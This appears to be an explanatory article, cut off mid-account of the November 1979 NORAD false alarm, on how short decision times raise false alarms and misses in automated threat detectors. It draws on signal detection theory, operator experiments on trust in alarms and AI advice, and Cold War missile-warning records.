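# Error rates of automated threat detection when decision time is short

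## How a shorter deadline changes false alarms and misses

An automated threat detector monitors a stream of sensor readings and raises an alert when they resemble an attack. Examples include missile-warning satellites and radars, warship combat systems, air and missile defense batteries, school cameras with gun-detection software, and programs that look for intruders on a computer network. All of them make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert when there is no threat. A miss, also called a missed detection or false negative, is a real threat that produces no alert, or none in time to act.

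Decision time is the time between a usable alert and the last moment at which a response still works. In a crisis it may be minutes or seconds, and it shrinks as the detector takes longer to gather evidence. If a weapon will arrive in two minutes and the defence needs one minute to respond, each second spent on further readings leaves one second less for people to judge the alert. An earlier alert rests on less evidence. At least under simple assumptions, we can calculate fairly exactly how much this increases false alarms, misses or both.

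### Evidence, threshold and sensitivity

Signal detection theory explains how a shorter deadline changes false alarms and misses. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists and physicians later adopted it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to any yes-or-no question that rests on ambiguous evidence, such as "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" The paper's main illustration is an eye test with invented numbers. Pressure ranges from 0 to 40 in normal eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The examiner picks a threshold, say 30, and calls every eye at or above it diseased. In threat detection, the threshold is the strength of evidence at which a detector or a person declares a threat.

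Some healthy eyes will measure above 30 and some diseased eyes below it. A better instrument shrinks the overlap but seldom removes it. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) from CREATE, a research centre on terrorism risk, states that dangerous and harmless air passengers will likewise overlap on a screening algorithm's predictive index, however accurate the algorithm is.

When the evidence stays the same, changing the threshold can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. In a breast-cancer example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy women. With the same mammograms, a radiologist who acts on a 2% probability finds 95 of the cancers but wrongly flags 50 of the healthy women.

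The quality of the evidence therefore needs a measure of its own. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average reading for threats and the average reading for non-threats, in standard deviations. If both sets of readings follow bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alert, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, for every possible threshold, is the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve. Moving it to a different curve takes better or worse evidence, and a shorter deadline usually means worse.

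### What waiting buys

Suppose a detector takes n independent readings. A threat shifts the average reading by μ, and the noise in each reading has standard deviation σ. Adding the readings together multiplies the shift by n but the noise only by √n, because independent errors partly cancel. So

d′ = (μ/σ) × √n

and if readings arrive at a steady rate, d′ grows with the square root of the observation time.

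A detector might have a d′ of 3 after 60 seconds but only 1.5 after 15 seconds. At 60 seconds, a threshold that misses 25% of threats gives false alarms on about 1% of non-threats. At 15 seconds, keeping misses at 25% raises false alarms to about 20%, while keeping false alarms at 1% raises misses to about 80%.

| Observation time | d′ | False alarms, with misses held at 25% | Misses, with false alarms held at 1% |
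|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 4.2 | 0.02% | 3% |
| 60 seconds | 3.0 | 1% | 25% |
| 30 seconds | 2.1 | 7% | 58% |
| 15 seconds | 1.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 seconds | 0.9 | 42% | 93% |

These figures come from the formula and don't describe an actual system. Cutting the decision time from 60 seconds to 30 produces seven times as many false alarms. Separation falls only with the square root of the time, but a good detector's errors lie in the thin tails of the bell curves, where a small loss of separation multiplies them.

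The assumption most likely to fail is that successive readings are independent. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) points out that researchers on early classification, the task of labelling a signal before all of it has arrived, do not make this assumption. Whatever causes one misleading radar return will often cause the next one too. If every pair of readings has a correlation of 0.1, d′ can never exceed about three times its value for a single reading, however long the detector waits. A short deadline then does less harm than the table suggests, and a second sensor of a different kind would help more than waiting longer. If an object is approaching, however, its later readings may be much clearer, and the last seconds then improve d′ more than the square-root rule predicts.

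### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The example so far fixes the observation time in advance. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, let the evidence fix it instead. His test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the readings so far would be with a threat present than without one. When the ratio climbs to an upper limit A, the detector raises an alert. When it falls to a lower limit B, the detector dismisses the event. In between, it takes another reading. BenZvi, Connolly and Westerhoff (2007), in *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy*, who adapted the test to the search for sources of cosmic rays, give Wald's settings for the two limits:

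A = (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate

B = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For misses of 25% and false alarms of 1%, A is 75 and B is about 0.25. If the readings in the running example form a continuous stream, Wald's test needs on average about 39 seconds when a threat is present and about 18 when none is. The fixed test with the same error rates needs 60. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) restates a theorem of Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that no other rule with equal or lower error rates needs fewer readings on average.

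The theorem holds only where the test may run for as long as it likes, and ambiguous events can keep it running for a long time. Suppose that a deadline stops it at 15 seconds. By then it has dismissed about 62% of the non-threats, but some 82% of real threats are still between the limits. Everything now depends on what the designers do with the open cases:

- If open cases count as threats, false alarms are about 38% and misses about 16%.
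- If open cases count as harmless, false alarms almost vanish and misses reach about 97%.
- If the detector goes by whichever hypothesis is ahead, false alarms are about 21% and misses about 26%.

BenZvi and colleagues derive a general bound for the last of these rules. After a forced stop, the false-alarm rate is at most the designed rate plus the chance that the evidence for a non-threat is between even odds and the upper limit when time runs out. The miss rate is at most its designed rate plus the chance that the evidence for a real threat is between the lower limit and even odds. With both error rates set at 0.1%, one of their tests typically needed 27 events to conclude that no signal was present, but they found that the cut-off had to be at around 180 events to add practically no error for every minimum signal strength they assumed.

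A designer who knows about the deadline can do better than cutting Wald's test short. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu (2007) worked out the best policy when each moment of delay carries a penalty and overrunning the deadline carries a larger one. Under this policy, the two limits move closer together as time passes until they meet. This happens because the value of another observation changes with the time remaining, as *CC-AOS* (2026) explains in general terms. Late decisions therefore rest on weaker evidence than early ones, even under the best possible policy. The result requires the penalty for overrunning to be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer; with a smaller penalty, the limits can widen. It also assumes that the deadline is independent of the readings, which fits an attack badly because a real missile imposes a deadline and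 a flock of birds does not.

Stopping early helps only if someone can use the time saved. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that, for readings that follow a bell curve, the test with the greatest chance of detection by a hard deadline never stops before that deadline. But when people need time to check an alert, a somewhat less certain alert at 20 seconds may be more useful than a more certain one at 60.

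### Where the threshold belongs

Any of these rules needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. Let p be the base rate, the share of examined events that really are threats. A false alarm costs C(false), and a miss costs C(miss), each compared with the correct decision. Once the evidence is in, an alert is the cheaper choice if the odds of a threat exceed C(false)/C(miss). By Bayes' rule those odds are the prior odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The detector should therefore raise an alert when

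likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [C(false)/C(miss)]

*Finding the Optimal Threshold* derives the same quantity for medical tests, as the slope of the ROC curve at the best cut-off. A learned detector gets its rule by fitting a model to example data. *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp* (2021) notes that a model that has learned to tell two classes of examples apart yields an estimate of the likelihood ratio. The theory therefore applies to such a detector as long as the data it meets resemble its training data and its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

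A crisis can lower the best threshold by making threats more likely. Suppose that one event in 10,000 is a threat and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold is then a likelihood ratio of about 10, at which the 60-second detector gives false alarms on 1.2% of non-threats and misses 23% of threats. Now suppose commanders conclude from intelligence reports that one event in 100 is a threat. The best threshold drops to about 0.1, which raises the false alarm rate to 23% and lowers the miss rate to 1.2%. If the reports are right, the lower threshold is a better choice than the peacetime one.

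If the reports are wrong, the same change does great harm. There are still only 100 threats among a million events. The lower threshold catches about 22 more of them but adds some 221,000 false alarms, or about 10,000 for each extra threat caught. By the commanders' own valuation, catching a threat justified at most 1,000 false alarms.

Short observation makes this worse because it lowers d′, and a change in expectations moves the threshold by a distance inversely proportional to d′. The decision therefore depends more on expectations when the evidence is weak. With 15 seconds of evidence, the mistaken belief raises the false alarm rate from about 1% to 79%.

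Not every crisis calls for a lower threshold, because a false alarm also does more harm when weapons are ready to fire on it. If that harm grows as fast as the danger, the best threshold stays the same. Swets and colleagues remarked that few people had tried to evaluate methods for choosing a threshold, while much more effort goes into accuracy.

Dynamic models of warning also include the timing of an alert. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) model an intelligence analyst who must either alert a superior now or wait for another signal. The model updates the probabilities of the enemy's possible positions and intentions, projects them forward, and compares the consequences of alerting now with those of alerting later. An alert counts as a miss if it leaves less time than the response needs.

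The model was tested on the ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when the only signal from the Japanese carriers was radio silence. The starting assumptions, drawn from American documents of the time, put the chance that the carriers' target was Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is, at 9.5%, and the chance that it was Manila Bay at 85.5%. An unwarned strike on Oahu was treated as 100,000 times as bad as an alert, and two days' warning was assumed to be necessary. With these assumptions, the model gives an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, although the probability of an attack there within the next few days was still tiny. On 5 December, the probability for the following four days was about 0.5%.

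So a very small probability can justify a warning when the loss is large enough. The date itself deserves less weight, because Blum and Paté-Cornell chose the costs with hindsight and report that the result is sensitive to them. Their model also assumes that an attack will come eventually, so an alert is at worst premature. That assumption fits the Pacific in late 1941 better than a crisis that may pass without an attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell also acknowledge that the model carries the analyst's prior beliefs forward and cannot reveal that they are wrong.

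### How many alerts are real

A person who receives an alert wants to know something that neither error rate supplies, namely the chance that this alert is real. That chance is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real threats. Real alerts make up a share p × H of all events, where H is the hit rate, and false ones a share (1 − p) × F, where F is the false-alarm rate. Therefore

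positive predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The 60-second detector catches 75% of threats and raises false alarms on 1% of non-threats. If one event in 10,000 is a threat, a million events contain 100 threats, which set off 75 alerts, and 999,900 non-threats, which set off 9,999. Of the 10,074 alerts, 75 (0.7%) are real, so an operator who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time.

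The detector in this example is good, and an alert from it multiplies the odds of a threat by H/F, which is 75. But the odds before the alert are only one to 9,999. For half of its alerts to be real at the same hit rate, its designers would have to reduce its false alarm rate to about 0.0075%. The same problem affects any detector that examines large numbers of harmless events, including detectors on computer networks. If the base rate actually rises to one in 100, 43% of the same detector's alerts will be real.

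### What a crisis changes

Accounts of false alarms in a crisis tend not to separate three effects that call for different remedies. First, there is less evidence because time is short. Second, the threshold for an alert is lower because commanders expect an attack, and the people who read the alerts may change their own thresholds too. Third, the mix of events may include more real threats, or more harmless things that look like threats, such as diverted airliners or friendly aircraft on unusual routes.

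The table applies each change separately to the running example. The lower threshold suits a base rate of one in 100, but the true rate is still one in 10,000. In the look-alike case, the average non-threat is one standard deviation closer to the threats than before.

| Situation | False alarms | Misses | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: 60 seconds, one threat in 10,000 events | 1% | 25% | 0.7% |
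| Less evidence: 15 seconds, misses held at 25% | 20% | 25% | 0.04% |
| Lower threshold, with the rise in threat mistaken | 23% | 1% | 0.04% |
| More real threats: one in 100 | 1% | 25% | 43% |
| More harmless look-alikes | 9% | 25% | 0.08% |

With either less evidence or a threshold set too low by mistake, about a fifth of harmless events trigger an alert, and hardly any alerts are real. An operator can hardly tell the two causes apart except by the miss rate. Raising the threshold again corrects only the mistaken setting; with 15 seconds of evidence, it would turn the false alarms into misses. The effects of look-alikes and shorter observation time are harder to separate because both lower the measured d′. To separate them, an investigator has to know how long the detector observed and what was actually in the sky.

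Real attacks are rare, so nobody has measured the miss rate of most warning systems in a crisis. If investigators study a night of false alarms with no attack, they can measure only the false alarm rate, and they cannot tell from that rate alone whether the sensors had too little time or the threshold was too low.

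## Experiments on how operators answer alarms

Most alerts reach a person before anyone acts on them. That person can respond at once, check the evidence first or dismiss the alert, and the detector's past errors affect the choice. Psychologists have studied this in simulated drone flights, baggage screening, face matching and air traffic control. Few of the experiments involve weapons, and the participants are mostly students or members of the public, so applying the results to a missile-warning crew requires some care.

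### Compliance and reliance

In papers of 2001 and 2004, the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways an operator can depend on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is staying at ease and getting on with other work when it is silent. In his analysis, a sensible operator's compliance depends on the share of alerts that are real (the positive predictive value), and reliance depends on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

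Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep the two apart. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while they also watched a gauge that the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials the gauge left its safe range, and the student had at least 18 seconds to notice and press a key. One group worked without help. The other three had an automated voice that announced failures, with different error rates in the 80 trials that counted:

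| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | Share of alerts that were real | Time to respond to an announced failure | Operators' own d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 56% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

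Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and the students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect. Students whose aid was prone to misses agreed with every alert and responded as fast as the group with the perfect aid. When the voice was silent, they kept checking the gauge, and they caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms accepted 93% of its true alerts, so they weren't ignoring it. But they took about four times as long to respond as the group with the perfect aid, probably because they looked at the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

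These results fit Meyer's analysis. But the aid that was prone to false alarms never missed a problem, so students had no need to check the gauge before a voice alert, and they checked it anyway. In the seconds before any alert, their joystick errors were significantly larger than those of the group with the perfect aid. False alarms had reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses had reduced only reliance.

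Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lead people to distrust the whole system because people notice a false alarm immediately but may notice a miss only later, if at all. The voice also interrupted one group in 72 of 80 trials and the other in only eight, which may have been distracting. The groups were small, with at most eight students each, and few real systems raise an alarm in 80% of harmless cases. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had similar results. It tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights with aids that were also 60% reliable. According to Dixon and colleagues' summary, frequent false alarms drew people's attention to the instruments behind the alarm and away from their other tasks, though the experiment was too small for a firm conclusion.

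These results suggest that a designer choosing a threshold underestimates the harm of a false alarm by counting only the wasted response. Each false alarm may also slow the operator's answer to the next real alert and take attention from other work while the alarm is silent. In the experiment, the delay was little more than a second, and operators had at least 18 seconds to spare. Checking a radar track may take much longer, and the operator may have much less time to decide.

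### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described this low-prevalence effect in a 2005 study of visual search. One explanation is that rarity changes a person's threshold but not their sensitivity. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, half of the images contained a gun or a knife, and the researchers justified this share by arguing that a different one would change participants' response bias but not their detection performance.

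To see how much such a change could matter, suppose a screener has a d′ of 2 and wants to make as few errors as possible, of either kind. If half of the bags contain a weapon, a screener using the best threshold misses 16% of weapons and wrongly flags 16% of harmless bags. If one bag in 100 contains a weapon, a screener using the best threshold flags only 0.05% of harmless bags but misses 90% of weapons. The screener misses more weapons because of adjusting to the base rate while treating both errors as equally bad, not because of carelessness or fatigue. For an airport that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the original threshold would still be best.

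The same applies to people who check a machine's alerts. If only 0.7% of the alerts are real, the reviewer is also searching for rare targets and will be tempted to demand strong evidence before believing any alert.

Deadlines can add to the misses. In the cabin-baggage experiment, an image left unanswered after 20 seconds counted as a "no weapon" response. Any screening system that lets a bag through when time runs out applies the same rule.

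### The cry-wolf effect and air traffic control

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to answer alarms slowly, or not at all, after many false ones. The slow responses in Dixon's experiment are an example. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots also complied less with cockpit traffic alerts as the alerts became more prone to false alarms.

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied how controllers responded on the job to conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts and recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long this took, and whether the two aircraft did come too close. They classed 47% of the alerts as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more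 likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there came too close no more often.

The share of false alerts was similar for the students (44%) and the controllers (47%), so it cannot explain why the students slowed down and the controllers apparently didn't. A more likely reason is that the controllers already knew what was happening. They watch the traffic constantly, and Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert came. The students had to turn away from another task and read a difficult gauge before they could judge whether the alarm was right. If this is the reason, the cry-wolf effect should be strongest where operators can't easily see the evidence behind an alert.

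Dixon and colleagues controlled the error rates in their experiment, whereas Wickens and colleagues compared facilities as they found them. Facilities with many false alerts may also differ from others in traffic, staffing or experience, and these differences could hide a real effect.

Some alarms are also wrong far more often than the ones they studied. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en-route centres were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based this on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, so a nuisance alert in their sense is not necessarily a false alarm. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers a West African control system in which experts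 judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months (99.4%) to be false, or about one false alert a day. Good responses to alarms that are wrong 47% of the time are weak evidence of how people would respond at that rate.

Conflict alerts are routine for controllers, who see them often and have standard explanations for them. It is less clear whether people answer unusual alerts differently. Dixon's experiment again comes closest to a direct comparison. One group heard an alert in 72 of 80 trials and another in only eight, and the second group responded more than four times as fast. But the second group's alerts were also always right, and the students knew it, so we can't separate the effect of rarity from that of accuracy. The rare alert also wasn't strange to them, since both groups heard the same voice say the same word. None of these experiments tested operators with an unexpected alert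 whose form or cause was new to them.

### Time pressure

People in a hurry tend to depend more on an automated aid. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure followed the aid more, and their results improved when it was highly reliable but worsened when it was not.

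Time pressure can help because people with plenty of time often overrule an aid that is more accurate than they are. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), Rice and Keller found in 2009 that unhurried operators tended to ignore the advice of a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried operators followed it and did at least as well as the aid. The 2013 experiment also varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when they were easy to find. This makes sense because a person who can see the target has less to gain from advice.

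In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people in the United States 78 pairs of faces, some for 2 seconds, some for 5 and some for 10. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the photographs showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer, with no time limit for either response. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

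The system's advice raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and it helped more at 2 seconds than at 10. Participants changed their verdict on 17.7% of trials at 2 seconds and on 14.8% at 10. Some of this difference would have occurred even if time pressure did not affect trust, because hurried first answers are wrong more often and therefore conflict more often with an accurate system. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces produced the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant.

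Even with the system's advice, participants reached only 77.6% accuracy at 2 seconds and 79.8% at 10. Accepting every verdict would have made them much more accurate, but it would also have made the human check pointless. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy by 44% at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 and 31% at 10, relative to their first answers. Hua and colleagues had predicted that people would accept more of its errors when they had less time. The results were in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition, which is too few to settle the question.

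Under time pressure people also look at less of the evidence. To measure this, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave participants 5 or 10 seconds per X-ray and had them uncover parts of it with a mouse. Rieger and Manzey (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found that a highly reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure in a simulated medical search. But hurried participants with an aid searched less of the image, and when operators examine less, their agreement with the machine is weaker evidence that it is right. People and aid together also still did worse than the aid alone.

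Explaining automated advice may not eliminate the errors that time pressure causes. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions and had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. A more transparent display improved their decisions but did not remove the harm from the shorter time limit, probably because people also need time to take in an explanation.

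The timing of the advice also matters. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compares advice that people see from the start with advice they see only after making a first decision. Under time pressure, people who saw it from the start were significantly faster. Over-reliance on the later advice rose slightly under pressure, though the researchers caution that this probably depends on how hurried people were at each stage. Most alarms work like advice from the start, since the operator hears the alarm before looking at the evidence. Hua and colleagues had participants commit to an answer first, which may make people more willing to resist bad advice than they would be with a real alarm.

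These results all depend on how accurate the aid is, which may change in a crisis. In the face-matching experiment, time pressure affected only the person. The system was still 92.3% accurate, so a person who had seen a face for 2 seconds was right to rely on it more. In a real attack, the detector also has less time to collect evidence, so its error rates rise at the same time as operators may be relying on it most.

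### AI advice on identifying aircraft

Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Strickland, Boag, Heathcote and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, report a typical pattern from a simulated air traffic task. People with an aid were more accurate than people without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

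Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft with the help of a human or AI adviser. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those with a little more tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who had the most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent also mattered.

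Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant sorted ten aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

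In the five easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. A statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI predicts that, when the AI was wrong, 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's would follow it.

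Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% is probably too high. The paper counts participants as following advice only if they switch answers. Its percentages are based on 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce (about 1,560 and 524). So the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

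The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but military training may not be the reason. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets also did better in practice, answering 77% correctly against 52% for the public, where guessing would give 50%. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but not for the three-year gap. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to how often the public changed theirs.

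The experiment compares groups of people rather than deadlines, so it doesn't show whether 7 seconds is worse than 10. It also tests only how people respond to wrong advice from a machine. When a detector misses an attack, the error that matters is the opposite one, in which people fail to act because the machine has not prompted them. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not measure this error.

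### Stakes, base rates and long watches

Mistakes in the laboratory had only minor consequences. Dixon and colleagues paid their students $9 an hour plus bonuses, and a wrong answer turned the screen red. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose, so real operators may comply less than the experiments suggest. But someone who fears missing an attack may accept an alert on weaker evidence. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

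Base rates are a bigger problem. Half of Dixon and colleagues' trials contained a failure, and half of the pairs in the face-matching task showed two different people. The simulated face-recognition system made one error in 13 on each kind of pair. If only one pair in 10,000 showed an impostor, only about one in 830 of the same system's alerts would be correct. Participants who have learned that a system is right 92.3% of the time have had a very different experience from a guard who has seen hundreds of false alerts. But an experiment with realistic base rates would take too long. To show one person 40 failures at a rate of one in 10,000, Dixon and colleagues would have needed 400,000 trials, or more than 3,300 hours.

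For the same reason, no laboratory reproduces months of uneventful watch. Hua's participants needed about 22 minutes and the cadets about 12. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 people monitor several simulated drones for two hours with little to do. Accuracy on the harder of two surveillance tasks fell over time, especially when the automation was unreliable, and people relied on the automation less as the session went on. These results are a warning about boredom, but extrapolating from two hours to a posting of several months would be rash.

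Records from real control rooms cover much longer periods, but they contain few real emergencies. The West African records cover 11 months and include only two true alerts, too few to estimate how often controllers fail to respond to one.

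## Routine and unusual alarms in Cold War missile warning

No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at the United States or the Soviet Union, so none of the alerts their warning crews received came during an attack, and the crews had even less experience of real emergencies than air traffic controllers do. American records from around 1980 are unusually full. They cover thousands of routine alerts that duty officers dismissed and a handful of unusual ones that sent bomber crews running to their aircraft.

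### The ladder of conferences

Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), described the system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites looked for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and minutes later ground radars tracked the missile. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so whatever causes a false detection in one will seldom cause one in the other. An intercontinental missile from the Soviet Union would arrive about 30 minutes after launch, and a missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner.

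Four command posts received the data: the US-Canadian air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles reported to all four directly. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis.

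Whenever the data suggested a threat or were merely ambiguous, the four posts held a conference call. There were three levels, and the senators' report gives counts for each:

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | Harmless sensor readings and changes to sensors | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | Detections that might threaten North America | 78 | 69 |
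| Threat assessment | Also senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judging the threat and taking first steps to protect forces | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | Also the president | Deciding on a response | 0 | 0 |

A display conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. According to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), a threat assessment usually required a second kind of sensor to confirm the first. The paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) states that NORAD then reported high confidence if more than one radar system confirmed the launch, and that normally only high confidence led to a missile attack conference. A White House call table of February 1977 from the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, has a looser rule, under which a medium assessment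 was enough.

In practice, officers took the second step on less evidence. In three of the four threat assessments in the table, there was no missile, and no second kind of sensor had reported one. An unnecessary threat assessment did little harm in peacetime, but a late one could have left aircraft on the ground.

### Routine alerts

Duty officers held about four routine display conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Hart and Goldwater explain that many natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground look like rocket motors in infrared, and that the detectors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch. The designers had in effect chosen a low detection threshold and relied on people to distinguish launches from other events.

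Conferences about possible threats were much rarer. Barrett and colleagues report between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. These figures must count only possible threats, because the seven yearly figures in their model include 78, the number of possible threats the senators reported for 1979. Anyone who mistakes them for counts of all the alerts crews handled will underestimate the total by a factor of 20 or 30.

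*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy officer, gives three reasons why false alarms seemed to be increasing. Crews were calibrating and testing more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had revised the criteria for holding a display conference. The first and third would raise the count even if activity in the sky had not changed.

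Soviet test launches were the typical routine alert. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that there were some 50 to 60 a year. Brown adds in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that duty officers quickly dismissed them, for example because the missiles were flying in a harmless direction. A few alerts lasted long enough or looked odd enough for SAC to alert crews or start engines. In 1985 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* still described the display conference as NORAD's routine response to a foreign launch.

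Barrett and colleagues counted either zero or two threat assessments in each year, and no missile attack conference is known to have taken place. Their count is probably too low for 1978. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported a seven-minute threat assessment on 21 June of that year. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, called it the third that year and attributed it to a computer error at a radar system that would be among the last to detect an incoming missile. An attack that no earlier sensor had detected was very unlikely from the start.

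From January 1979 to June 1980, there was about one threat assessment for every 37 conferences on possible threats. None of these figures is strictly a false-alarm rate, because the public record omits the harmless events that the sensors ignored. There are no data on the miss rate in a real attack.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 3 October 1979, a radar on Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom told Brzezinski the experience had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

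A much larger alarm followed five weeks later. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the reserve centre showed a massive Soviet attack shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a 2020 posting by the National Security Archive.

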